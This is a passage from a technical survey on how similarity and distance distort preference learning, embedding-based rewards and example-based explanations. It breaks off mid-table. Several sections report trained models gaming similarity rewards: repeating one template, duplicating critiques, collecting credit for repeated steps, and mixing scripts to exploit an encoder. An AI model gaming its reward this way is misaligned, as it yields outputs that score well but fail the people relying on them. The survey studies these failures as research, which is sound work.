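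Their simplest example has one judge and three answers: a at (1, 0), b at (0, 0) and c very close to b, say at (−0.01, 0.01). If the judge's weights are (0.1, 1), the answers score 0.1, 0 and 0.009, so the judge prefers c to b. If we fit a linear reward to the judge's choices, with the length of its weight vector fixed at 1, the best weights are about (1, 0.004). The answers then score 1, 0 and −0.01, which puts b above c.

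The fit goes wrong because the weights have a fixed total length, so making some larger means making others smaller. The options differ more in the comparisons with a, so getting those clearly right lowers the loss a great deal. The comparison between b and c adds almost the same loss whichever way the model ranks them. With several judges, the length doesn't need to be fixed, because their disagreements keep the weights from growing.

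The problem persists even with a more flexible reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for simple neural networks of any fixed width, with suitable limits on their parameters. For linear rewards, they prove under further assumptions that the problem disappears if the compared answers differ equally often in every direction and by the same amount. Real data are far from meeting this condition, but the result suggests choosing or reweighting comparisons to come closer to it. Xie and colleagues did something similar by dividing each pair's loss by the distance between its answers.

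Equalizing the lengths makes a comparison between two near-copies count more, whereas clone weighting makes it count less because both answers have small weights. A developer could combine the two methods by reducing the weight of near-copies only when they are compared with other answers, but would still need to know whether a small difference changes the wording or a fact.

### Easy and hard comparisons

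Even without duplicates, the similarity of two options affects how reliably people choose the better one. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, analyse a formula that the psychologist Henry Halff proposed in 1976:

P(i preferred to j) = F((u(i) − u(j)) / d(i, j)),

where u is the value of an option, d is a metric that measures how different two options are, and F is an increasing function with F(0) = 1/2. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which F is the logistic function and every two options are the same distance apart.

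In a 1969 experiment by Tversky and Russo, prison inmates in Michigan saw pairs of rectangles and had to pick the larger. One rectangle was paired with each of two slightly smaller ones, which were equal in area. The inmates chose correctly 85% of the time when the smaller rectangle had a similar shape and 67% of the time when its shape was very different. The Bradley-Terry formula can't produce both figures, because the difference in area was the same in both pairs.

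The same thing happens with preferences. In a story that He and Natenzon credit to the statistician L. J. Savage, a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. A shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical except for small improvements such as a bell. The child immediately prefers it to the first bicycle but still can't decide between it and the pony.

The moderate-utility model predicts more reliable choices between similar options only when the gap in value is the same. Nearly identical answers usually differ little in value as well, and dividing a small gap by a small distance can give a large or small result. The model is therefore compatible with Lambert's point that labels on nearly identical answers are noisy.

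A reward model that ignores distance can get the sizes of the gaps in the wrong order. Take one pair of answers with a value gap of 1 at distance 0.5, and an unrelated pair with a gap of 2 at distance 2. With the logistic function for F, the results are:

| Pair | True gap | Distance | Gap / distance | People who choose the better answer | Gap in a Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar answers | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 2 |
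| Dissimilar answers | 2 | 2 | 1 | 73% | 1 |

The better answer still gets the higher fitted reward in each pair, but the size of the gap affects the reinforcement learning phase. In the ideal solution to that phase, the odds between two answers change by a factor of exp(βΔr), where Δr is the reward gap and β sets how strongly training favors higher reward. With β = 1, the true gaps would multiply the odds of the better answer by 2.7 in the similar pair and 7.4 in the dissimilar pair, whereas the fitted gaps would raise the odds more in the similar pair.

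With more than two options, a Bradley-Terry fit can even rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a plain bicycle is worth 0, a bicycle with a bell 1 and a pony 2, and that the dissimilarity is 0.5 between the two bicycles and 4 between the pony and either bicycle. People choose the bicycle with a bell over the plain one 88% of the time, the pony over the plain bicycle 62% and the pony over the bicycle with a bell 56%. If all three comparisons are equally common, the fit gives the plain bicycle 0, the pony about 1.0 and the bicycle with a bell about 1.2. The bicycle with a bell ranks above the pony because it wins one easy comparison by a wide margin, while the pony wins two hard ones narrowly.

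A developer could correct the fit by multiplying each fitted gap by the distance between the answers. This works if the distance is the one that affected the person's choice. If an encoder instead puts the answers the person finds similar 2 apart and the ones they find dissimilar 0.5 apart, the correction changes the fitted gaps from 2 and 1 to 4 and 0.5, which is further from the true gaps of 1 and 2.

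He and Natenzon show that choices contain some information about the right distance. Suppose people prefer i to both j and k, choose i over j more often than i over k, and choose j over k at least half the time. The gap in value between i and k is then at least as large as the gap between i and j, so i and k must be further apart than i and j. They also prove that the model fits choice probabilities if and only if those probabilities meet one condition. Under that condition, if people choose i over j with probability 0.6 and j over k with probability 0.8, they must choose i over k with probability above 0.6, whereas under the Bradley-Terry model that probability must be above 0.8.

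### Difficulty or disagreement?

Most preference datasets pool the choices of many people, which makes it hard to tell difficult comparisons from differences in taste. In a snack experiment described in *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026), people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% and KitKat over fruit snacks 61%. If everyone shared the same values and every comparison were equally easy, the last figure would be at least 84%.

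It looks as if chocolate and fruit are hard to compare. But four groups of people who never hesitate produce exactly the same figures:

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat | M&M's | fruit snacks |
| 23% | fruit snacks | KitKat | M&M's |
| 16% | fruit snacks | M&M's | KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat | fruit snacks | M&M's |

Differences between people's fixed rankings cannot explain some patterns of choices. If 90% choose A over B and 90% choose B over C, people with fixed rankings must choose A over C at least 80% of the time, because at most 20% disagree with at least one of the first two choices. If only 60% chose A over C, that would suggest the comparison was hard.

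Si developed a statistical test along these lines and applied it to the snack data and to a set of judgments about which images look more alike. In both datasets, differences between people explained the data better than differences in difficulty did. The image data suggest that pooled similarity judgments may look inconsistent simply because people judge similarity differently.

The moderate-utility model can still describe each person despite this finding, but a developer should check for disagreement before estimating distances from pooled choices. The rectangles are better evidence of difficulty because one of them really is larger, although people could still differ in how they misjudge tall and wide shapes.

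### Skips and response times

A person might skip a comparison because they found it hard. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, describe B-Pref, a benchmark that simulates people who skip comparisons between very similar or very different recordings of a robot's behavior. In the moderate-utility model, these two kinds of skip have different causes, since very similar options tend to have a small gap in value and very different ones tend to have a large distance between them. We can't tell from a skip alone which cause applies. Because B-Pref isn't based on human data, as Lindner and El-Assady note, it shows how skipping might affect training but not when people skip.

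More research supports using response times. People tend to decide faster when they have a stronger preference. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports that, in tests with image preferences, a reward model trained on both choices and response times clearly outperformed one trained on choices alone. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) also cites evidence that response times make a person's preferences easier to identify.

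Much of this work uses the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches one of two thresholds, at a and −a, and then chooses the matching option. If v is the average speed at which evidence builds up and s is the size of the noise, then

average choice = tanh(av/s²),

average time = (a/v) tanh(av/s²),

where a choice counts as +1 for one option and −1 for the other. Dividing the first by the second gives v/a, in which the noise cancels. So times can separate a weak preference from a noisy one, which choices alone cannot do.

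This corrects for similarity if a large distance adds noise to the decision, because v still reflects the gap in value and dividing by time recovers it. If a large distance instead slows the build-up of evidence, v reflects the gap divided by the distance, and the times contain the same error as the choices. The table applies both possibilities to the two pairs of answers above, with a = 1.

| Effect of distance | Pair | True gap | Better answer chosen | Average time | Recovered gap |
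|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds noise | Similar | 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1 |
| Adds noise | Dissimilar | 2 | 73% | 0.23 | 2 |
| Slows evidence | Similar | 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1 |
| Slows evidence | Dissimilar | 2 | 73% | 0.92 | 0.5 |

If dissimilarity between answers adds noise to people's judgments, they should choose between dissimilar answers quickly and carelessly, but if it makes them gather evidence more slowly, they should take longer. Savage's child, who hesitates between a pony and a bicycle but immediately picks the better of two bicycles, fits the second account. If that account is right, a quick choice shows that the answers were easy to compare, not necessarily that one was much better.

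Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, make a stronger claim for response times. They prove that a simple transformer can't always learn a new person's preferences from choices alone, even with unlimited examples, and that adding response times solves the problem. But the proof depends on the network applying one fixed linear rule to a summary of the person's choices. Under the same assumptions, ordinary logistic regression would recover the person's preferences from enough choices.

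Response times are also harder to interpret for text than for images. People can take in two pictures at a glance, but their response time for two long chatbot answers includes reading time. Two similar answers may be quicker to read than two different ones, so a short response time could reflect similarity rather than a strong preference.

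## What goes wrong when closeness is itself the objective?

In the ideal point model, which dates from 1950, distance determines what people prefer, whereas in the moderate-utility model it affects how reliably they choose. Each person has an ideal combination of features in mind, which need not match any real item, and prefers whichever option is closer to it. In *As you like it* (2018), Massimino and Davenport point out that, under this model, too much of a feature can be as unwelcome as too little. For example, someone who takes one sugar in tea prefers that to either none or three. A score that is linear in the amount of sugar can't represent this preference, because if it is higher for one sugar than for none, it must be higher still for three.

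### How a wrong metric leads to a wrong ideal

The model needs a rule for what counts as closer. Straight-line distance gives every feature equal weight. A Mahalanobis metric is more flexible:

d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ M (x − y)),

where M is a symmetric matrix that makes the distance positive whenever x and y differ. The numbers on the diagonal of M set the weight of each feature, and the others let features interact. Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, give the example of a shoe buyer who wants one material at $50 and a different one at $200.

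Suppose a person's ideal is at (0, 0), and the options are at (2, 0) and (0, 1.5). The straight-line distances are 2 and 1.5, so someone who judges by them prefers the second option. If M gives the first axis a weight of 0.25 and the second a weight of 1, the distances become √(0.25 × 2²) = 1 and 1.5, and the person prefers the first option.

A learner has to work backwards, from choices to the ideal. Massimino and Davenport explain that, with a known metric, each choice places the ideal on one side of a boundary midway between the two options. If the learner has the wrong metric, it draws the boundary in the wrong place. Suppose the person uses the weighted metric and the learner assumes straight-line distance. The person chooses (2, 0) over (0, 1.5), and also (−2, 0) over (0, 1.5). For an ideal at (a, b), the learner reads those choices as

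4a − 3b > 1.75 and −4a − 3b > 1.75.

Adding the two gives b < −0.58, although the person's answers were correct and the true value is 0. The learner would then recommend an item at (0, −1) over one at (0, 0.5), even though the second is twice as close to the person's ideal.

More data can expose the error. If the person also chooses (2, 0) over (0, −1.5), the learner gets 4a + 3b > 1.75, which contradicts the second inequality, so no ideal fits all the choices. But a learner that allows for some careless answers may treat the contradiction as noise.

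### Learning the metric along with the ideal

The remedy is to treat the metric as unknown too. For options x and y and an ideal u, the difference between the squared distances is

xᵀMx − yᵀMy + (x − y)ᵀv, where v = −2Mu.

The term uᵀMu appears in both squared distances and cancels. The unknowns M and v enter only linearly, so if people could report exactly how much closer one option was, finding both would be a matter of solving linear equations. Real answers reveal only which option is closer. Xu and Davenport therefore proceed in steps:

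1. Find a matrix M, and a distance from the ideal to each item, that agree with the recorded choices as well as possible and are roughly consistent with a single ideal.
2. Use M and those distances to solve for the ideal.
3. If desired, hold the ideal fixed, estimate M again, and repeat.

However many questions one person answers, their choices can't determine the overall scale of M, because multiplying M by 10 changes every distance but no choice. If the person gives no weight to a feature, their choices also can't show how much of it they would ideally like. Neither gap matters for predicting that person's choices.

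The amount of data needed is a bigger problem. With d features, M contains D = d(d + 1)/2 separate numbers and the ideal contains another d. For an embedding with 1,000 dimensions, that makes 501,500 unknowns. *One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) reduces the data needed from each person by assuming that everyone shares one metric and differs only in their ideals. With K people, each then has to answer at least d + D/K questions on average.

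| People sharing a metric | Minimum comparisons per person, 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 501,500 |
| 100 | 6,005 |
| 1,000 | about 1,500 |
| 10,000 | about 1,050 |

These minimums assume exact reports of how much closer one option is, and simply choosing the closer option gives less information. The comparisons must also cover more than half a million different items, because the number of items needed grows with the square of d.

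Recruiting more people can't bring the number of comparisons needed from each person below 1,000. Wang, So and Vinayak (2024) prove in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* that if each person makes d comparisons or fewer, the answers generally contain no information about the metric, even with infinitely many people. Each new person adds an unknown ideal described by d numbers, and the learner can adjust those numbers to fit that person's answers under any metric.

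The theorem does not cover special arrangements of items. In the example above, choosing (−2, 0) over (0, 1.5) and (2, 0) over (0, −1.5) was enough to rule out straight-line distance, because the two pairs lie along parallel lines. A more useful exception is when items fall into groups that each vary in only a few ways. If the films in one genre differ along five directions, a few more than five comparisons per person within that genre can help. The learner estimates the metric for each group and then combines the estimates. Wang and colleagues tested this on synthetic data.

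### Does everyone share a metric?

Canal and colleagues defend the shared metric by arguing that people usually agree about which items are alike, even when their preferences differ. That is plausible for colors, one of the things they study. But both they and Wang and colleagues assume this agreement without testing it, and the evidence in earlier sections is mixed. Tversky's vehicle ratings suggest that people weight features similarly, while Si's image data suggest that they weight them differently.

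Ideal point models also raise a conceptual problem, because researchers use the metric in two ways. Canal and colleagues treat it as a description of how people perceive items. Xu and Davenport also use it to express what matters to a buyer, so a price-conscious buyer gives more weight to price than to color. Two buyers could agree about which shoes look alike and still need different metrics because one of them doesn't care about looks. People who agree about similarity therefore may not share the metric behind their preferences.

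When the assumption fails, a difference in metrics looks like a difference in ideals. Suppose a second person also has an ideal of (0, 0) but judges by straight-line distance, and so chooses (0, 1.5) over (2, 0). A learner that applies the first person's metric to everyone interprets this choice as a − 3b < −1.25, which rules out the true ideal. It wrongly infers that the two people want different things, much as the observer in an earlier section misread Alice's walk to the fast-food place. Fitting a separate metric to each group of like-minded people would help, but it would lose much of the reduction in comparisons. In a group of ten, each person would have to make at least 51,050 comparisons.

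### Rewards for resembling a reference

A developer can skip inferring the ideal by supplying it directly, as a reference answer or a goal, and rewarding the model for getting close to it. The metric then comes from an encoder trained for another purpose. Yu and colleagues list straight-line distance and cosine similarity as common choices of metric.

Plashchinsky (2025), in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, used a stronger "parent" model to write one reference answer for each prompt. If e_p and e_c are the embeddings of the parent's answer and the smaller "child" model's answer, the reward is

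R = (max(0, cos(e_p, e_c)))^α,

where α ≥ 1 sets how much the reward favors very close answers. The parent was GPT-4o-mini and the children were versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They trained for 100,000 attempts on each of five tasks, such as naming an adjective's opposite or rewriting a positive sentence as a negative one. For comparison, Plashchinsky trained the same models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

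The correctness reward stayed near zero because the small models almost never gave the right answer. With the cosine reward, the average reward rose to between 0.7 and 0.8 for opposites and between 0.6 and 0.8 for copying a text. This increase supports the practical case for distance rewards in the first section, but the published curves track reward rather than accuracy, so they don't show how often the answers were right. An exact copy would score 1, so the copying model must often have produced something else.

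Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, used a similar reward to teach a four-billion-parameter model Tibetan. After a short round of ordinary training on examples, the model wrote eight candidates for each prompt, and an encoder adapted to Tibetan and Chinese compared each with a reference. If s is the cosine similarity and τ a threshold, the reward is

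R = 0 if s ≤ τ, and (s − τ)/(1 − τ) if s > τ.

The threshold stops the model from earning anything for answers no better than those it could already produce.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents*, reward similarity between individual steps instead of whole answers. Their agents attempt a household or shopping task several times. Usually, every step of a failed attempt is penalized, including steps that also appear in a successful attempt. Here, a model takes two steps together as input and scores how well each failed step matches each step of a successful attempt. A strong enough match earns credit under the same rescaling formula, but only if it falls later in the successful attempt than all previous matches.

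With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the new method's success rate was 93.7% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, against 86.7% for the method it builds on. On the shopping test WebShop, it was 74.8% against 65.0%. The older method's figures come from its original publication, so small differences in set-up may account for part of the gain.

### Close but contradictory

Reshaping a similarity score can't repair a bad ordering. If the reference were the statement about religion and politics from the first section, the encoder's cosines would give these rewards:

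| Reward | Opposite near-copy | Agreeing paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Cosine to the power of 4 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Threshold of 0.8, rescaled | 0.35 | 0.10 |

All three rewards favor the contradiction, and the reshaped ones favor it more strongly. The effect of that stronger preference depends on the training algorithm. Zhang and colleagues use GRPO, which scores each answer by how far its reward lies above or below the average for the same prompt, usually divided by the standard deviation. When every answer clears the threshold, this division cancels the rescaling, except for its effect on how much the reward counts relative to other rewards. The answers stay in the same order, so training would still push the model towards the contradiction.

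Plashchinsky's tasks on opposites and sentiment are vulnerable to this problem. If the encoder places "I hated the trip" near "I loved the trip", a model asked to reverse the meaning of the second sentence can earn a fairly high reward by repeating that sentence.

Xu and colleagues may have run into the same weakness in practice. In preliminary experiments on mathematics and code, their method gave no clear improvement. They think the matching model can't reliably separate a correct step from a subtly wrong one because it wasn't trained to. Steps in household tasks are easier to tell apart, since "open the fridge" and "open the cupboard" differ in an obvious word. They acknowledge that even there, the method can credit steps that look alike but have different effects. They didn't measure how often that happens.

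### Repetition and templates

If one wording scores well for many prompts, a similarity reward does little to push the model to try others. The reward for Plashchinsky's sentiment model jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there, while the variety of the model's outputs collapsed. The model apparently found a family of negative rewrites that scored well and used them for the rest of training.

*BERT as a Teacher* (2020) rewarded a text generator for resembling a training corpus, as measured by embeddings. Direct speech appeared in 40% of the corpus but in 95% of the generator's output. With a reward based on shared word sequences instead, the figure was 99%, so the problem isn't specific to embeddings. A generator that maximizes any fixed score will tend to repeat whatever scores best.

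When a reward adds up many matches, a model can also get credit several times for the same thing. Suppose a successful household attempt includes one walk to the fridge, and a failed attempt includes five. If each match is worth 0.8, the failed attempt earns 4.0. The rule that credit must move forward reduces this to 0.8. Without the rule, success on ALFWorld fell from 93.7% to 90.1%. This overall drop is within the variation between training runs, and each version had only three runs. The losses were much larger on two of the harder kinds of task, from 88.6% to 66.5% for examining an object under a lamp and from 90.9% to 77.8% for placing two objects. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that models rewarded for matching human critiques exploited the same flaw by repeating identical critiques.

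Zhang and colleagues describe another exploit. Their encoder handles both Tibetan and Chinese, so they feared it would reward a mixture of the two, and they added a separate reward for keeping to one script. Without this script reward, the model often mixed languages. When the main reward combined embedding similarity and BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, removing the script reward cut the final similarity from 0.62 to 0.23.

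That result fits poorly with their explanation. A model that had learned to exploit the encoder should have ended with a high similarity score, but the score fell from 0.56 before reinforcement learning to 0.23. The training may have broken down instead. A run with the embedding reward alone and no language check would have been a cleaner test, but they didn't report one.

### Good answers that are far from the reference

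A reference is one good answer, and other good answers may be far from it. The ideal point model has the same limitation because it assumes a single ideal. It can't represent someone who likes tea hot or iced, but not lukewarm. Changing the Mahalanobis metric wouldn't help, because the point halfway between two options is never further from the ideal than both of them. If hot and iced tea are both close to the ideal, lukewarm tea must be close too.

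The Tibetan experiments show how this affects evaluation. Zhang and colleagues compared their model, which was trained on similarity, with one trained on the same data to imitate the references word by word. For headlines, where many wordings can work, the imitating model was slightly closer to the references (average similarity of 0.650 against 0.640). But GPT-5.2, as judge, preferred the similarity-trained model's headlines in 51% of comparisons and the imitating model's in 35%. For translation, where the source text leaves less freedom, the imitating model was closer to the references (0.83 against 0.72) and also won more comparisons (59% to 34%).

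The similarity reward didn't produce the highest similarity, but the model trained on it kept more of its existing ability. After the translation training, it averaged 47.0 on a Chinese reading test, compared with 41.8 for the model trained by imitation. The gentler updates of reinforcement learning may explain this difference as much as the reward does.

Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, train models on multiple-choice medical questions, so they can check the answers directly. One of their rewards measures how closely a model's reasoning resembles an expert explanation written by a larger model. It compares words instead of embeddings, dividing the number of distinct words the two texts share by the number that appear in either. If the reference is "the drug is safe in pregnancy", then "the drug is unsafe in pregnancy" scores 5/7, or 0.71, and "pregnant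 women can take it" scores 0.

Researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model twice, once with a reward for the correct answer alone and once with the resemblance reward added. The model's accuracy before training was 65.0%.

| Training questions | Correct answer only (%) | With resemblance added (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 69.4 | 68.0 | −1.3 |
| 10,000 | 67.6 | 65.7 | −1.8 |
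| 24,660 | 70.2 | 65.8 | −4.4 |

Adding the resemblance reward lowered accuracy every time, and the drop was largest with the longest training. Kansal and Jha attribute this to "aesthetic mimicry", in which the model copies the look of expert reasoning without its logic. But when they added a different reward in the same way, for mentioning the medical concepts needed to reach the answer, accuracy also fell at all three sizes. Part of the loss may therefore occur because any second goal pulls training away from correctness.

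### Does optimization widen the gap?

Some widening follows from selection alone. Suppose similarity scores and human ratings both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, follow a normal distribution, and correlate at 0.6. A developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest similarity:

| Answers to choose from | Similarity of the chosen answer | Its expected human rating | Gap |
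|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

The gap doubles, but the answers keep getting better, so a growing gap is not enough to show that a reward does harm. A reward does harm when ratings fall as the score rises, which requires the correlation to weaken or reverse among the highest-scoring answers.

The best evidence that quality falls when closeness is the objective concerns word overlap. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) picked the best of up to 2,048 candidate summaries either by ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, or by a reward model trained on human choices. Picking by ROUGE gave worse summaries than picking by the reward model, and quality began to fall with far fewer candidates.

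Milder optimization can be harmless. In *Semi-Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Text Generation* (2023), a model trained directly on ROUGE also got the best human ratings of the systems compared, though the human evaluation used only 50 summaries.

Embeddings should be harder to exploit than word overlap, because a model can't raise the score just by inserting the right words. According to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), moving from word overlap to measures of meaning greatly reduced this kind of exploitation. But embedding similarity is still a weak predictor of what people prefer. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) used similarity to a reference answer to predict preferences, and even OpenAI's strongest embedding model did significantly worse than a trained reward model.

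Training experiments support this, but they used automated judges. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) trained small models on four rewards for open-ended answers. A language model judge rated the models trained with two learned scorers well above those trained on measures that match tokens with a reference. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) tested BERTScore, which matches the embeddings of individual words, on the task of reconstructing a text from a model's internal activations. Training on BERTScore barely changed the score and slightly reduced how much of the original's gist and detail the reconstructions kept. Training directly on gist or on detail improved both but lowered BERTScore, so the score was a misleading measure of either. But because training on BERTScore hardly raised it, the experiment doesn't show that optimizing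 the score makes it a worse measure.

*Cobra Effect in Reference-Free Image Captioning Metrics* (2024) trained captioning models on metrics that compare a caption with the image instead of with a human-written caption. The models scored higher on every metric they trained on, but their captions became full of repeated words and less like the human-written ones. The repetition is an obvious fault, although the study measured the decline with other automatic metrics.

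A direct test would have people rate a model's outputs at several points while training raises an embedding score. None of these experiments did this. There is good evidence that embedding rewards can favor templates and misjudge good answers, but no one has measured how quickly human ratings fall behind the score or whether they eventually drop.

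## How does the mismatch affect the comparison of explanations?

An overseer who can't check a model's answer directly may check its explanation instead. Similarity matters when a program explains a decision by showing similar past cases, when a researcher scores how alike two explanations are, and when a developer rewards a model for giving an explanation that resembles a person's.

### Showing people similar cases

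*Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) studies programs that help people classify images by showing them labelled examples. For a new chest X-ray, the program finds the closest healthy X-ray and the closest one with pneumonia in its training data, and shows both without giving its own prediction. A person would naturally choose the label of whichever looks more like the new image. This works only if images the program encodes as similar also look similar to people.

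Liu and colleagues trained an image network on two kinds of data at once. One was the usual class labels. The other was a set of human choices, in which online workers saw a reference image and picked which of two candidates looked more like it. For each choice, the training minimised

max(d(reference, chosen) − d(reference, other) + 1, 0),

where d is the straight-line distance between representations. If the chosen candidate is 3 away and the other is 2 away, the loss is 2, so training moves the chosen one closer and the other further away. Once the chosen candidate is closer by at least 1, the loss is 0. This loss and the classification loss had equal weight.

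Workers made 4,000 choices about photographs of butterflies and moths and 2,000 about chest X-rays. Other workers, none with medical training, then classified new images using examples. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| How the program picked the two examples | Butterflies and moths | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| At random from each class | 77.5 | 65.9 |
| Closest from each class, standard network | 60.5 | 63.8 |
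| Closest from each class, jointly trained network | 95.3 | 79.1 |
| Closest from the predicted class, furthest from the other, standard network | 79.5 | 77.0 |
| Closest from the predicted class, furthest from the other, jointly trained network | 97.8 | 90.0 |

On X-rays, people were 15.3 percentage points more accurate with the jointly trained network's closest examples than with the standard network's. The standard network by itself classified about 97% of images correctly in both tasks, yet its closest examples helped people no more than random ones on X-rays and made them less accurate on butterflies and moths.

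These gains are surprisingly large, because workers saw little difference between the two networks' closest examples from the correct class. They found the jointly trained network's example more similar to the new image only 53.2% of the time for butterflies and moths. For X-rays the figure was 51.6%, which chance could explain. The gains are probably larger because a decision depends on two examples, one from each class. If the standard network's closest moth looks very much like the butterfly being classified, people will choose "moth" however good the butterfly example is. The comparison left out the example from the wrong class, so it couldn't detect this effect. In simulations with an artificial observer, the jointly trained network usually had a larger advantage on the wrong-class example than on the correct-class one.

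The simulations are evidence against the explanation that human choices helped only by adding information about the classes, which they could do because people often pick the candidate from the same class as the reference. Training on choices between two candidates of the same class, which contain no information about which class is correct, gave the artificial observer an accuracy of 96.0%, compared with 89.7% for the standard network. Training on choices derived from the labels alone gave 72.3%.

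The last two rows of the table come from a method that Liu and colleagues call persuasive and advise against using. Showing the furthest example from the other class makes the network's prediction look obvious, which helps people when the prediction is right but misleads them when it is wrong. The results also provide little evidence about doctors, because the X-ray choices came from laypeople, who, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, may judge by superficial features.

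The rule for picking similar cases matters even when the network stays the same. *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compared 14 such rules. One test checked whether the top example belonged to the predicted class. Another used classes that combined several kinds of thing and checked whether the top example was the same kind as the new image. The dot product of the final representations passed the first test 58% of the time and the second 28% of the time, while their cosine passed 89% and 64% of the time.

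The best rule, the cosine between the gradients of the training loss, scored 99.6% and 75% on the two checks. It is closely related to the neural tangent kernel, which determines how feedback spreads when training changes the whole network. Part of its success on the class check comes from the gradient's dependence on the label. Neither check involved people, so both rely on the assumption that people would accept any example with a matching label.

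In *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier (2020) doubts that people who can't see why two cases count as similar will accept one as an explanation of the other. It is also unclear how similar the cases need to be. Hüllermeier suggests using four cases instead of two. For example, if the manager of a mathematics journal wants to know why the journal got a B, the program could show an A journal and a B journal that differ only in that the first publishes 100 more articles a year, then another A journal that publishes 100 more than the manager's. This shows the manager which difference mattered. Like Gentner's theory of analogy, the method uses a shared relation rather than overall resemblance, but Hüllermeier did not test it on users.

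### Do people see the resemblance?

Some networks make decisions by comparing new cases with past ones. ProtoPNet, an image classifier, learns a set of prototypes, which are small patches from training photographs. It compares these with every part of a new photograph and predicts the class whose prototypes match best. Its explanation shows the matching patches side by side. If d is the distance between two patches' representations, their similarity score is log((d + 1)/(d + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite. The score is 0.69 at a distance of 1 and 2.4 at a distance of 0.1.

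Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that people can understand such explanations only if they and the network agree on which patches are similar. Using networks trained to recognize 200 bird species, they showed that a network can score patches as similar when they look different to a person, and as different when they look alike.

In one experiment, researchers changed each pixel value in part of a photograph by at most 8 on a scale of 255, too little for a person to notice. The network then matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than it had given the head. It still classified every altered photograph correctly, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

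This noise was designed to cause the error, but the other experiment used a problem that could arise by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEGs. They then gave the network the same test photograph with and without compression. The two versions looked almost identical, but without compression the similarity to the prototypes fell sharply. The network had learned to use traces of compression as a clue to the species, and the patches in its explanation did not show this. Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that people would find the two versions alike, which seems safe here.

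In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) recruited 950 online participants for 19 studies of four explanation methods. These were ProtoPNet; ProtoTree, which compares an image with one prototype at each branch of a decision tree; and GradCAM and BagNet, which color the regions of an image that mattered most. Participants rated how similar each prototype was to the matching part of the photograph. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the network's similarity scores was 0.06.

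The result for ProtoPNet is harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues treated a negative rank correlation as the sign of agreement and found −0.25 in one study and −0.52 in another, neither significant. The reported p-values are consistent with a test on only ten data points, where a correlation weaker than about 0.63 would not be significant. The −0.52 result is therefore compatible with moderate agreement between people and the network.

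Participants also used explanations to judge whether predictions were right. In a separate task, they saw four predictions for one photograph, each with an explanation, and had to pick the correct prediction. The next table gives the results for bird photographs as percentages. The last column covers photographs that the network had classified correctly, and guessing would score 25% there.

| Method | Right predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed | Found the right one of four |
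|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |

With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. They still valued the explanations, and would switch to a model without them only if it was 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, depending on how much was at stake.

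Later studies found similar problems. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), 15 users rated only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's as totally useful for identifying the class. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) collected human judgments on 1,156 pairs of a prototype and its matching patch. Every alternative to ProtoPNet that it compared, except TesNet, produced worse matches than ProtoPNet.

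Part of the difficulty is that a single matching patch doesn't show whether the match is in color, shape or texture, which is an instance of the problem Goodman described. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) therefore shows several patches for each prototype, so that users can look for what the patches have in common. In a test, users who saw these explanations were right 62.1% of the time. Users who saw ProtoPNet's explanations were right 51.5% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

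### Scoring how alike two explanations are

Asking people to compare explanations is slow, so researchers often compute a similarity score instead. Many explanations are attribution maps, which give each part of an input a number for how much it contributed to the output. Researchers compare a model's map with one from a person, or with the model's own map for a slightly different input. The choice of score can determine the result of the comparison.

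Suppose a person's map for a bird photograph gives 8 to the head, 4 to the wing and nothing to the tail or background. Three invented models produce these maps:

| Map | Head | Wing | Tail | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
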